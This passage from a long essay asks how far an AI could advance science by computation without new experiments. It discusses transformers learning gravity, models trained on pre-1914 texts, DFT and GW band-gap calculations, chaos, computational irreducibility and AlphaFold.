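To test whether the transformer had learned anything like gravity, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further, this time to predict the force on each planet. A physicist who already thinks in terms of masses and distances would need few examples to learn this. The transformer received the true force at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

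They then repeated the exercise with the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated solar systems, and used symbolic regression to turn the transformer's outputs into a formula. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance. The data did not cause these errors, because a very simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

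Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and a number for ten of those moments, and asked it to fill in the missing numbers. They told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. All three models could state Newton's law, so their difficulty was recognising that it applied. The trial covered only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better.

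The likely explanation is that a model learns what its training rewards. The team found a similar pattern in the board game Othello, where models that almost always chose legal moves often had a wrong picture of the board. The wrong board often allowed the same moves as the right one, so the models could still choose legal moves. For planets, a model can predict the next position from Kepler's ellipses without using forces at all.

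Solomonoff's ideal reasoner prefers short programs, so it would settle on one law of gravity, which describes ten million solar systems very briefly. Ordinary training has no such strong preference, so it can produce a patchwork of rules that predicts well. Such a patchwork can still be useful, as AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes are, but nobody can apply it to tides and spacecraft, as people did with Newton's law.

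### A reply, and what it had to assume

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argue that the experiment's design caused much of the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins like words in a vocabulary, so the model starts training with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model's internal map of space was still badly distorted, which would make it hard to work out distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

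Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates, with random noise added so the models would learn to recover from small errors. What the models encoded depended on how many positions they received. A model given 100 earlier positions encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less exactly. A model given only two positions encoded the force almost exactly and the ellipse less well. They call the first a Keplerian model and the second a Newtonian one.

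A transformer can represent Newton's force if someone sets up the task suitably. But the choice to show the model two positions came from knowing Newton's mechanics, in which the present position and velocity determine what happens next. A model that sees only two positions can predict the third accurately only by working out something equivalent to the acceleration, because over a short interval a planet's next position is roughly twice its present position, minus its previous one, plus its acceleration times the square of the interval. The star's pull was the same in every simulated system, so the acceleration and the force were the same thing.

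The Newtonian model also predicted less accurately, because a long record of positions helps to cancel out noise, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked the Keplerian model.

Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they found the force inside the network because they knew what to look for, and that the network did not produce an equation. A network may also contain a quantity without using it on a new problem, and Vafa and colleagues were testing whether it gets used. The reply therefore gives good reason to doubt that transformers are incapable of learning such laws, but much less reason to expect an unknown law to emerge from training on data alone.

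### Models that have read only old books

A more ambitious test would start from what scientists had written rather than from data on planets and pendulums. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on material from before general relativity and seeing whether it can arrive at the theory. Success would be strong evidence that reasoning over existing data can produce a major discovery.

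Several groups have built models that could in principle be given such a test. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one called TypewriterLM on English texts from 1700 to 1913. They mention the Einstein test as a possible use for such models but do not attempt it, and their other results suggest that trying it now would be premature. On a set of harder school science questions, most with four possible answers, TypewriterLM got 27.9 per cent right, where guessing would give about 25. Talkie, a larger model with a 1930 cutoff, got 35.6 per cent, and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, got 51.6. Unfamiliar modern wording may account for some of the gap, since TypewriterLM did better on a different test after the researchers rewrote it in older prose.

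If a model cannot answer school science questions, its failure to find general relativity is weak evidence about whether the theory could have been worked out from the text it was trained on. Old text is scarce, which makes it difficult to improve the model much. TypewriterLM's collection contains 54 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, while developers train modern models on trillions. Almost 98 per cent of the collection is library books, and scientific papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13 per cent. The collection is also entirely in English, whereas Einstein published in German and Ricci and Levi-Civita's standard account of the mathematics he needed was in French.

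A success would raise the opposite problem, because the answer might have been in the model's training data. Researchers call this leakage, and it is hard to prevent. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' notes from their texts, but found that TypewriterLM had still learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to the library catalogue, which may date a journal by the year of its first issue. A journal that began before 1913 could then bring in volumes published decades later. Talkie, despite its 1930 cutoff, could name the American president in 1936.

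Later knowledge can also enter a model when developers train it to answer questions, because they often use answers written by a modern model. Luo and colleagues guarded against this by allowing only answers made of words from an old source passage, plus common words such as "the".

Testing for leakage is difficult. One method is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to descriptions of events before and after its cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, reports that this method can mislead. Another model assigned relatively lower probabilities to later events even though its training texts included the history from which the test was drawn.

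The other method is to ask the model directly about later events. Luo and colleagues did this with one version of TypewriterLM, which gave correct information about 20.3 per cent of the events before 1914 and 0.6 per cent of the later ones. The share of later events that leaked into its training text is probably higher than 0.6 per cent, because the model recalls only about a fifth of the events it was supposed to learn. If it recalls leaked events equally well, about 3 per cent of the later events leaked. The real figure could be lower if some correct answers were lucky guesses, or higher if leaked events appeared less often in the text and were harder to recall.

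A leak of that size may not matter much for most historical research, but a single stray page about curved spacetime could invalidate the Einstein test. The examiners could also give the answer away in their question. If they ask the model to explain both Mercury's orbit and the fact that all materials fall alike, they tell it that these two facts, out of everything known in 1913, belong together.

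### Mathematics and theoretical physics

Mathematics is a cleaner test because a proof needs no measurement. The axioms already contain everything that follows from them, so the limit on what computing can add to data is no obstacle. The only remaining work is to derive the consequences, which a machine can do.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, October 2026). The company's claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, came from the same model. One of the manuscripts concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Another offers a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

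Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A proof that passes this check is extremely reliable if the statement in Lean means what the mathematicians intended. The check does not show whether a result is interesting or new. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), OpenAI says that the results without such proofs could contain errors. By 7 October other mathematicians had had only one day to read the manuscripts, so there was still little evidence for the results without Lean proofs beyond OpenAI's word.

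If the proofs hold up, they are strong evidence that a machine can discover a great deal by thinking alone. It is less clear how far this applies to physics. A theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations shows what the equations imply, but people still have to measure real water to learn how closely it follows them.

Theoretical physics lies somewhere between the two. OpenAI's *How Researchers Are Using AI to Chase a New Physics* (2026) describes FERMIACC, a system built by physicists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics. When a particle collider produces an unexpected result, FERMIACC's AI agents propose a new particle or force, use standard physics software to simulate the collisions it would cause, and compare the simulated collisions with the recorded data. The system applies fixed rules to check that the proposed particles interact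 and decay in permitted ways. A full cycle can take less than ten minutes, where a graduate student might have needed weeks.

This is OpenAI's own account of a product built on its models, and the successes it reports are in speed. It cites no independent evaluation and no confirmed new particle. Its main example also shows why speed may not be enough. In 2015 the Large Hadron Collider recorded an excess that looked like a new particle, and physicists wrote about 500 papers on it. The excess disappeared as the collider gathered more data. FERMIACC could have produced many of the explanations in those papers in an afternoon and saved a lot of effort, but physicists still needed data from more collisions to learn whether the excess was real.

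### The enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). Enzymes are molecules, mostly proteins, that speed up chemical reactions in living things. This appeared to be the kind of result that optimists expect, in which an AI finds something in biology that people had missed.

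The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) that a research group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

Both accounts can be true, since Anthropic said only that Claude had helped. Claude may have seen something in the findings that the group had not. But if the group is right, the case is poor evidence that an AI can do without laboratory experiments, because the AI began with the results of four years' research on the same system. The models of old texts raise the same difficulty, since judging them also depends on what information they had already been given. A superintelligence with access to every recorded result would also have had the Copenhagen findings, but one limited to published papers would have lacked any the group had not yet published.

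## How much can be calculated from known laws

Physics resembles mathematics where its laws are known. Erwin Schrödinger published the central equation of quantum mechanics in 1926. With some corrections for relativity, the properties of ordinary matter follow from it much as theorems follow from axioms, but they are difficult to calculate.

### The size of an exact answer

titotal, who took apart the falling-apple example, has proposed a test from computational physics: calculate the band gap of an unfamiliar material to within 1 per cent. The band gap is a range of energies that no electron in the material can have. It determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb, and transistors depend on it. Physicists state it in electronvolts (eV), and silicon's is about 1.1.

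In its short form, Schrödinger's equation is *H*Ψ = *E*Ψ. The wave function Ψ assigns a number, called an amplitude, to every possible arrangement of all the electrons. *H* combines the electrons' energy of motion, their attraction to the nuclei and their repulsion of one another, and *E* is the total energy. Because the electrons repel one another, where one is likely to be depends on where all the others are, so nobody can solve the equation exactly by treating the electrons one at a time.

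Table salt has 28 electrons for each pair of sodium and chlorine atoms. Suppose a computer divides space into a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all. Each electron could be at any of these points, so there are 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, possible arrangements, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

That is titotal's figure, and it counts the electrons as if they carried name tags. In fact they are identical, and swapping two of them only changes the sign of the amplitude, a property called antisymmetry. The computer therefore needs one amplitude for each set of 28 occupied points. Leaving aside spin, a two-valued property of electrons that would raise the total again, the number of sets is

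1000! / (28! × 972!) ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁴.

Antisymmetry shortens the list of amplitudes by a factor of more than 10²⁹, but storing one amplitude per atom would still take more atoms than ten thousand Earths contain. Titanium dioxide, a common white pigment, has 76 electrons in the repeating unit of its usual crystal, for which the same grid gives about 10¹¹⁵ amplitudes. Titotal's figure of 1,000 electrons is much too high.

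Physicists usually want individual numbers, such as a material's band gap, and they have spent a century looking for ways to calculate them without writing down the wave function.

### Density functional theory

The most popular way is density functional theory, or DFT. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a system of electrons depends only on their density, meaning how much negative charge there is at each point. On the salt grid, a density is 1,000 numbers instead of 10⁵⁴. The lowest energy is

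*E*₀ = min over ρ of { ∫ *V*ρ + *F*[ρ] },

where ρ is the density and *V* describes the pull of the nuclei. *F* is a rule that takes in a whole density and gives back the electrons' energy of motion and repulsion. Physicists call it the universal functional, because the same *F* applies to salt, silicon and the molecules in a liver cell.

The theory is exact, but nobody has a practical formula for *F*. In 1965, Kohn and Lu Sham found a way to calculate most of *F* exactly and approximate only a small remainder, the exchange-correlation energy. They did this by imagining electrons that exert no force on one another but have the same density as the real ones. A computer starts with a guess at the density, calculates the average force field it would produce, solves Schrödinger's equation for one electron at a time in that field, and adds up the results to get a new density. It repeats the cycle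 until the density stops changing.

The simplest approximation, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas of the same density. It is quick but gets band gaps badly wrong. *Quasiparticle Self-Consistent GW Theory* (van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev) reports that LDA gives gallium arsenide a gap of 0.21 eV, while the measured gap is 1.52 eV. *Low-scaling GW calculations of quasi-particle energies for extended systems* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple functionals can even misclassify germanium, a semiconductor, as a metal.

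### GW and its cost

Part of the trouble is that a band gap concerns adding an electron to a material or removing one, and Kohn and Sham's imaginary electrons were never meant to describe that. The GW method models these changes directly. An added electron pushes its neighbours back, and the thinned-out region around it partly cancels its charge, so it repels distant electrons less strongly. The method calculates how an electron moves through the material (*G*) and the strength of the weakened repulsion (*W*), then multiplies the two to correct the energy levels. Physicists usually do this once, starting from a DFT result. In the self-consistent version, they feed the corrected levels back into the calculation until the levels stop changing.

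titotal compares the costs for a computer with 128 processor cores. The time for LDA grows roughly as *N*³, where *N* is the number of outer electrons, and the time for GW as *N*⁴. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons and GW takes 100 times as long, the times are as follows.

| Outer electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
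| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

The table is a fair warning that a calculation can be possible in principle and useless in practice. But the exponents belong to particular algorithms, and people keep improving the algorithms. *Abinit 2025* (2025), a description of one physics program, gives *N*⁴ for the traditional GW method and *N*³ for a newer version. Zhang, Lin and colleagues observed growth of about *N*^2.7 on the crystals they tested. At that rate, titotal's 19,000 years would shrink to about 48. On test molecules, Zhang, Wu and Su (2025), in *Formal O(N3) scaling GW calculations by block tensor decomposition*, observed growth of about *N*², which would bring it down to two years. (Both conversions keep titotal's 100 minutes as the starting point, though a new algorithm may start slower.)

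Larger computers shorten the wait further. *StochasticGW-GPU* (Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combined random sampling with graphics processors to calculate band gaps for silicon clusters of up to 10,001 atoms and 35,144 electrons. Each energy level took minutes, with a statistical error below 0.03 eV. *PWDFT-SW* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) extended DFT calculations to 16,384 carbon atoms on a Chinese supercomputer. An AI far better than people at designing algorithms would presumably improve on all these results.

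### The errors that remain

GW calculations of band gaps are approximate, and running them faster does not make them more accurate. For gallium arsenide, which has a measured gap of 1.52 eV, the single-pass version gives 1.29 eV and the self-consistent version gives 1.77 eV. Van Schilfgaarde and colleagues found that the self-consistent errors were systematic, usually overestimates of 0.1 or 0.2 eV in simple semiconductors. The overestimate was larger for titanium dioxide, where the method gave 3.78 eV against a measured 3.1 eV.

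*Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent comparison. It tested four versions of GW against experiment, using several million processor-hours. The most advanced version accounts for the attraction between an excited electron and the hole it leaves behind. On the 94 materials with results from every method, its average error was about 0.3 eV, compared with 0.82 eV for HSE06, a widely used density functional. For a material with a band gap of 3 eV, an error of 0.3 eV is 10 per cent, ten times what titotal's test allows. This version also needed so much computing that the researchers tried it only on crystals with six or fewer atoms in the repeating unit, and finished 101 of 171.

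Some of the disagreements came from experimental errors. For beryllium selenide, the calculated gap was 3.98 eV, while the reference data listed a measured value of 5.5 eV. Großmann and colleagues concluded that the experimenters had measured a different, larger energy step in the same material. A later X-ray study had found a gap of 3.8 ± 0.2 eV, so in this case a calculation from known laws was a better guide than a published measurement.

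The calculated band gap of diamond is 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5 eV, but Großmann and colleagues explain that two errors nearly cancel. The method leaves out the vibration of the atoms, which makes the calculated gap about 0.4 eV too large, and a second error makes it too small. Physicists can recognise this cancellation because they have measured diamond. For a material that nobody has made, they would have to work out from theory alone whether the errors cancel or add up.

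### What complexity theory proves

Even a superintelligence might not be able to find the exact universal functional, or a formula so close to it that the difference would never matter. *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory* (Schuch and Verstraete, 2007) showed that computing the functional to high accuracy is "QMA-hard". QMA is a class of problems whose answers a quantum computer can check quickly if given the right quantum state. Finding that state may be beyond any computer, including quantum ones.

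Their proof starts with a grid of interacting quantum spins, for which other researchers had already shown that finding the lowest energy is QMA-hard. By inserting extra spins and applying strong magnetic fields to them, they rebuild each complicated interaction out of simpler ones. They end with the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop around a square grid and repel each other when they share a site, with a separately chosen magnetic field at each site. Real electrons in a suitably designed force field would behave this way. Anyone with a fast method for evaluating *F* could therefore find the lowest energy of such a system by routine minimization, and so solve every problem in QMA on an ordinary computer. Almost no computer scientists believe this is possible, though nobody has proved that it isn't.

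The theorem applies only to a method that works for every arrangement of electrons, including arrangements designed to encode a difficult puzzle in the magnetic fields. It also requires an accuracy that becomes stricter as the system grows, whereas Schuch and Verstraete point out that a fixed accuracy is usually enough and that DFT is highly successful in practice. In an appendix, they show that finding the best answer with the Hartree–Fock method, an older approximation, is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route. Yet chemists have used Hartree–Fock routinely for decades. Likewise, mathematicians have found the shortest route through tens of thousands of points, because particular cases are often far easier than the worst one.

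Physics also gives a reason to expect ordinary substances to be easier. A crystal that forms as a liquid cools has settled into a state of very low energy, and a large enough quantum computer could simulate that cooling. If no quantum computer could find the lowest-energy state in a reasonable time, the real material would probably get stuck in a higher-energy state, as glass does. This is a plausible argument, not a proof, but it suggests that chemists seldom handle the substances that make the theorem true.

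### Functionals that a network learns

titotal expected machine learning to make such calculations faster more than it made them accurate, since most models learn from DFT results and inherit the errors in them. The exception titotal allowed for was a better exchange-correlation term, and a team at Microsoft has since produced one. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, describe Skala, a neural network that replaces the usual hand-written formula. They trained it on about 400,000 energy differences from calculations that are much more accurate than DFT and much too expensive for everyday use.

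Chemists aim for errors below 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol). At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted speed about fivefold. On GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical problems, Skala's weighted average error is 2.8 kcal/mol. The best conventional functional in the comparison that needs similar computation has an error of 5.6, and the best of a type that needs more computation has 3.2. Skala's average error is lower for the energy needed to pull a small molecule apart into atoms, at 0.92 for the 183 molecules most like its training data and 1.23 for all 200. On one set of reaction barriers, its average error is 1.75, enough to make the predicted speed wrong by a factor of nearly 20.

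Luise and colleagues also found that Skala came to satisfy a physical rule they had not built in. The rule is that electrons must move faster, on balance, when they avoid one another. A version trained only on the energies needed to pull molecules apart violated the rule for most of the atoms they checked, while the version trained on the full range of data satisfied it.

Skala was trained on atoms and molecules, so its results for solids test whether what it learned applies more generally. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, September 2026) reports that Skala's average band-gap error on 15 materials was 0.43 eV, compared with 1.18 eV for PBE, a popular functional that needs little computation, and 0.40 eV for PBE0, which needs more. But when the researchers used Skala to calculate the spacing between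 atoms, all ten test crystals came out too small, by between 1 and 2 per cent on average. The exact functional is the same for molecules and solids, but an approximation learned from molecules may not work equally well for both.

Both Pototschnig and colleagues and Großmann and colleagues took the positions of the atoms from experiment before calculating band gaps. An AI studying a material that no one has made would have to calculate the positions too. As a remedy, however, Pototschnig and colleagues propose training the network on slower, highly accurate calculations for solids. If that works, it will improve first-principles calculation without new laboratory measurements.

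### Quantum computers

Richard Feynman suggested in the early 1980s using one quantum system to imitate another. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, and *n* qubits can hold 2ⁿ amplitudes. In principle, 181 perfect qubits could hold the 2 × 10⁵⁴ amplitudes of the salt example.

A quantum computer can hold the amplitudes, but finding the right ones can still be hard. If someone supplies the starting state, the computer can follow how it changes in a time that grows only as a modest power of the number of electrons. No known method lets an ordinary computer do this in general. But the standard procedure for finding a material's lowest energy works well only if the quantum computer can first prepare a state that already resembles the answer, and nobody expects an efficient way to do this for Schuch and Verstraete's hard cases. In 2023 the chemist Garnet Chan and many collaborators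 looked for evidence that quantum computers would have an exponential advantage in finding the lowest energies of typical molecules. They concluded that nobody had found any yet, partly because conventional methods do so well on the same molecules, though smaller gains might still be useful.

Quantum hardware still needs to improve a great deal. In 2025 researchers at the company Quantinuum used error-corrected qubits to calculate the energy of a hydrogen molecule, which has two electrons. The error was roughly 10 kcal/mol, ten times what chemists aim for, and a laptop can solve the same problem almost instantly. In 2021 researchers estimated that a much harder calculation, for the cluster of iron and molybdenum atoms that bacteria use to capture nitrogen from the air, would need about four million physical qubits running for just under four days. Researchers have since found designs that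 need fewer qubits.

### Chaos

More computing power does not help when a small error in the starting measurement ruins the forecast. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states move apart exponentially. If the starting error is δ and it grows at a rate λ, then after a time *t* it is δ*e*^(λ*t*). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest tolerable size, Δ. Solving for the time gives

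*t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Forecast length grows only logarithmically with measurement precision. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Making the initial measurements a thousand times more precise would add about 20 days, because the smaller error would take about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024) to reach the size of the original one. Another 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement.

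The effect depends on λ, the rate at which errors grow. In the solar system, errors grow about tenfold every ten million years. An uncertainty of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to only 150 metres after ten million years, but after 100 million years it is as large as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

A double pendulum is at the other extreme. *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling*, a pseudonymous paper, used IBM researchers' published film of a real one. It fitted the standard equations of motion to 16 recordings and tested the forecasts on five others. Forecasts from the equations typically stayed close to the real pendulum for 0.91 seconds, compared with 0.50 seconds for those from a small neural network.

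To find out how much of the failure came from the equations, the author ran them twice, from two starting points that differed by too little for the camera to measure. The two runs stayed close for 1.40 seconds. Perfect equations could therefore have extended the forecast by only about half a second, and a camera ten times as sharp would add roughly one second more. This is one blogger's unreviewed analysis, and the camera's speed is disputed, which could make all the times a fifth shorter. But the analysis separates two of the powers of Laplace's intellect, knowing the laws and knowing the starting state. A superintelligence could correct the equations, but it would not come close to forecasting the next minute without a far better measurement of the starting state.

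Weather may be harder to predict than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that λ stays the same however small the error is, but in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this may not be true of the atmosphere. Small eddies change faster than large storms, so an error confined to small eddies grows quickly and then spreads to larger ones. Each improvement in the measurements then extends the forecast by less than the one before. In a standard model of turbulence, the time an eddy takes to change is proportional to its size to the power ⅔. Halving the size of the smallest eddy that the instruments can detect then adds 63 per cent as much time as the previous halving did. If one halving adds five days, the next adds about three and the one after that two, and the total never exceeds 13.5 days, however many halvings follow. The argument implies that no finite improvement in the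 instruments would allow a forecast for a particular day much more than two weeks ahead. It depends on how the atmosphere's energy is shared between large and small movements, and nobody has proved it from the equations of fluid flow.

Machine-learning models have given researchers a new way to test the two-week limit on weather forecasting. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim took GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, and adjusted the starting conditions of its forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts matched the weather that followed. The adjusted forecasts had 86 per cent less error at ten days and remained better than guesswork beyond 30 days. This is weaker evidence against the limit than it may appear, because Vonich and Hakim could find the adjustments only by knowing what the weather had done. When they gave the same starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather,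 the improvement was at most 21 per cent, so much of the adjustment must have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig ran the machine-learning model Pangu-Weather from pairs of starting states that were almost identical, and the differences between them grew much too slowly. A model with that defect would make the atmosphere seem predictable for longer than it is. Whether forecasts are limited to about two weeks is therefore still an open question, and machine-learning models may be poor tools for settling it.

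Chaos doesn't prevent physicists from calculating averages. Individual water molecules move chaotically, but physicists can still calculate water's density because it doesn't depend on where any one molecule goes. Most questions about materials and medicines also concern averages. Chaos is a serious obstacle when an AI has to predict what a particular storm or tumour will do next.

### Computational irreducibility

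Some systems may be hard to predict even for someone who knows the rule and the starting state exactly. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can find the outcome substantially faster than going through every step. The Wolfram Institute's firm "no" to the question of whether AI can solve science is based on this idea. An astronomer can use a formula to calculate a planet's position in a hundred years without working through the positions in between, but nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30, the cellular automaton on which Finzi and colleagues' language models made no progress.

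Mathematicians have proved part of this. A theorem from 1965 guarantees that some problems take a long time on any computer. For example, some can be solved in about *n*³ steps but never in *n*², where *n* is the length of the input. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110, another simple automaton, can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row, so no general method can answer every question about its long-term behaviour. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that predicting rule 110 is among the hardest problems of its class to speed up by dividing the work among many processors.

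These results establish that irreducible processes exist, but not that any particular process in nature is irreducible. Even for rule 30, Wolfram was offering a prize in 2019 for a proof that there is no shortcut to the cells in its central column. His broader claim, that almost every process that isn't obviously simple is as sophisticated as any other, is a conjecture. An irreducible process can also have predictable features, just as water has a calculable density even though its molecules move chaotically.

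Irreducibility also wouldn't make an experiment necessary, because a computer could still take all the steps, and it might take them faster than nature does, as it does with planets. For molecules, nature is usually faster. A simulation that tracks every atom in a protein advances by about a femtosecond at a time, so simulating one second of the protein's motion takes about 10¹⁵ steps. At a million steps per second, which is very fast for such work, that would take more than 30 years. Someone could observe the same process in a test tube in one second. The slow simulation is not always necessary, though. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating the folding, but it first had to learn from measured structures.

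### Unknown particulars

Even if an AI could solve Schrödinger's equation exactly and instantly for any number of atoms, it couldn't tell how well a particular block of silicon conducts electricity without knowing what is in the block. titotal makes the same point about the band gap. One phosphorus atom for every million silicon atoms makes silicon conduct roughly a million times better at room temperature. The AI would also need to know the temperature. Silicon's band gap shrinks from 1.17 eV near absolute zero to 1.12 eV at room temperature, a change of 4 per cent, so an AI that didn't know the temperature could fail titotal's 1 per cent test.

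Großmann and colleagues calculated that a perfect crystal of copper sulphide has no band gap, while experimenters report one of 1.1 to 1.2 eV. Real samples are disordered and usually don't contain exactly two copper atoms for each sulphur atom. In earlier calculations, small shifts in the atoms' positions were enough to open a narrow gap. To predict the gap measured in a sample, a physicist would need to know how its atoms are arranged.

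titotal's most vivid example concerns a password. An AI has a week of chat with an employee and must guess the employee's ten-character password at the first attempt. With 26 letters and ten digits, there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ possibilities, or 52 bits. People choose passwords badly, so the AI could start with much better odds than that, and it could learn the employee's language and interests from the chat. But suppose that the password is the name of the employee's first cat, and that a stranger named the cat before the family adopted it. The chat may then contain practically no information about the name, and no amount of modelling the employee's brain will supply it.

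Two people with the same diagnosis may have tumours with different mutations. Calculating from the laws of physics which mutations a person has would require an impossibly detailed description of that person's past, so doctors examine a sample of the tumour.

### Designs that work without exact prediction

Engineers rarely need the exact answer, which is the best reply to much of the pessimism about calculation. Chip makers purify silicon until hardly any impurities remain and then add the ones they want, so they don't have to predict which impurities a block contains. Bridge builders allow for uncertain loads by making the bridge stronger than they expect to need. In both cases, people choose a design for which the unknown details don't matter much.

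Rough calculations are useful in the same way. titotal describes how physicists search for materials. A simulation that takes little computation discards 90 per cent of the candidates, one that takes more discards most of the rest, and a laboratory makes the few that remain. If each round discards 90 per cent, ten of a thousand candidates reach the laboratory. The simulations may be wrong about many materials and still save 990 attempts, provided they don't discard all the good ones. A superintelligence with better approximations might need to make only two or three materials, but it would still need to make those unless its calculations were so reliable that nobody needed to check them.

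How far this reply applies depends on the design. *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling* gives the example of the engines that lifted the Saturn V moon rocket. Engineers fired them about 3,200 times at full scale during development, and about 2,000 of those tests were part of the effort to stop a violent interaction between the flame and the sound waves in the chamber. The engineers had plenty of freedom to choose a forgiving design, but they could not tell which designs were forgiving until they fired them. Better simulation would surely have saved many of the tests, though nobody can say how many.

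Yudkowsky has described a more extreme case, in which a superintelligence uses almost no experiments to design proteins that assemble themselves into a microscopic factory. titotal guesses that nobody could calculate such a design, because whether the machine works depends on how the proteins interact with everything around them as well as on their shapes. Critics replied that an intelligent designer would look for a simpler machine, or another route to the same goal, whose behaviour it could predict. titotal answered that the critics should show that such a route exists. Neither side has done the calculation, and they disagree about who has the burden of proof.

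When a design can't be made to tolerate errors, people can often measure and correct as they go. A dragonfly catches about 95 per cent of the insects it chases without forecasting their whole flight. It changes course within 30 to 70 milliseconds when its prey swerves, so its predictions have to hold only for a fraction of a second. Automated insulin pumps also rely on frequent correction. Nobody can calculate a diabetic patient's blood sugar for next Thursday, but a sensor under the skin measures it every few minutes, and the pump adjusts the dose.

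## How far models trained on past experiments replace new ones

A trained predictor is a model that learns from many past experiments to predict the result of a similar new one, without solving the equations of physics. Its designers supply pairs of inputs and measured results, and a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those results.

A chemist can estimate some boiling points by hand from past measurements. Hexane, heptane and octane are chains of six, seven and eight carbon atoms with hydrogen attached. Hexane boils at 69 °C and octane at 126 °C, so a reasonable estimate for heptane is the midpoint, 97.5 °C. The measured value is 98 °C. Calculating it from Schrödinger's equation would be far harder, because that would require modelling a great many interacting molecules in a liquid.

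The same data would be misleading for hexanol, which is hexane with one oxygen atom added. Its molecules weigh almost the same as heptane's, but it boils at about 157 °C because the oxygen makes them cling to one another. Hydrocarbons lack this effect, so a model trained only on them would have no basis for predicting it, though one also trained on water and ordinary alcohol might.

The general rule is simple in its crudest form. Suppose a predictor just copies the result of the nearest measured case, which lies at a distance *d* from the new one, and suppose results change by at most *L* per unit of distance. Then

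error ≤ *L* × *d*.

For these chains, *L* is about 30 degrees per carbon atom. Predictions are therefore reliable where measured cases lie close together or where results change slowly. It is hard to know which cases count as close. Hexanol and heptane have nearly the same molecular weight, but they boil at very different temperatures. Much of what a neural network learns is a better measure of distance than weight, but it has to learn that from measurements too.

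A model can accurately predict heptane's boiling point without a new experiment, but only because people have already measured those of hexane and octane. The number of experiments a model can replace therefore depends on how many new cases resemble the old ones.

### AlphaFold and the structures behind it

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and most proteins fold into a particular shape. For decades biologists have measured these shapes and deposited them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, put the number of unique proteins with a known structure at about 100,000, and the work behind each one at "months to years". Even at six months each, that comes to 50,000 years of laboratory work. (*AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* counts differently,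 and gives just over 180,000 structures for some 55,000 distinct proteins.)

Determining a protein's structure by experiment is slow because a laboratory has to produce enough of the protein, purify it and find conditions in which it can be measured. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* notes that the attempt may fail at any of these stages. Only 35 per cent of human proteins had an entry in the Protein Data Bank at the time, and the entry often covered just a fragment of the chain.

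AlphaFold 2, built by Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind, learned from the protein structures released up to 30 April 2018. It also drew on the amino-acid sequences of billions of proteins from all kinds of organisms, which contain clues about shape. Suppose two amino acids with opposite charges touch in the folded protein. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may stop working unless another mutation reverses the other. When two positions keep changing together across related species, they are therefore probably neighbours in the folded protein. The network combines such clues with what it has learned about how measured proteins are arranged.

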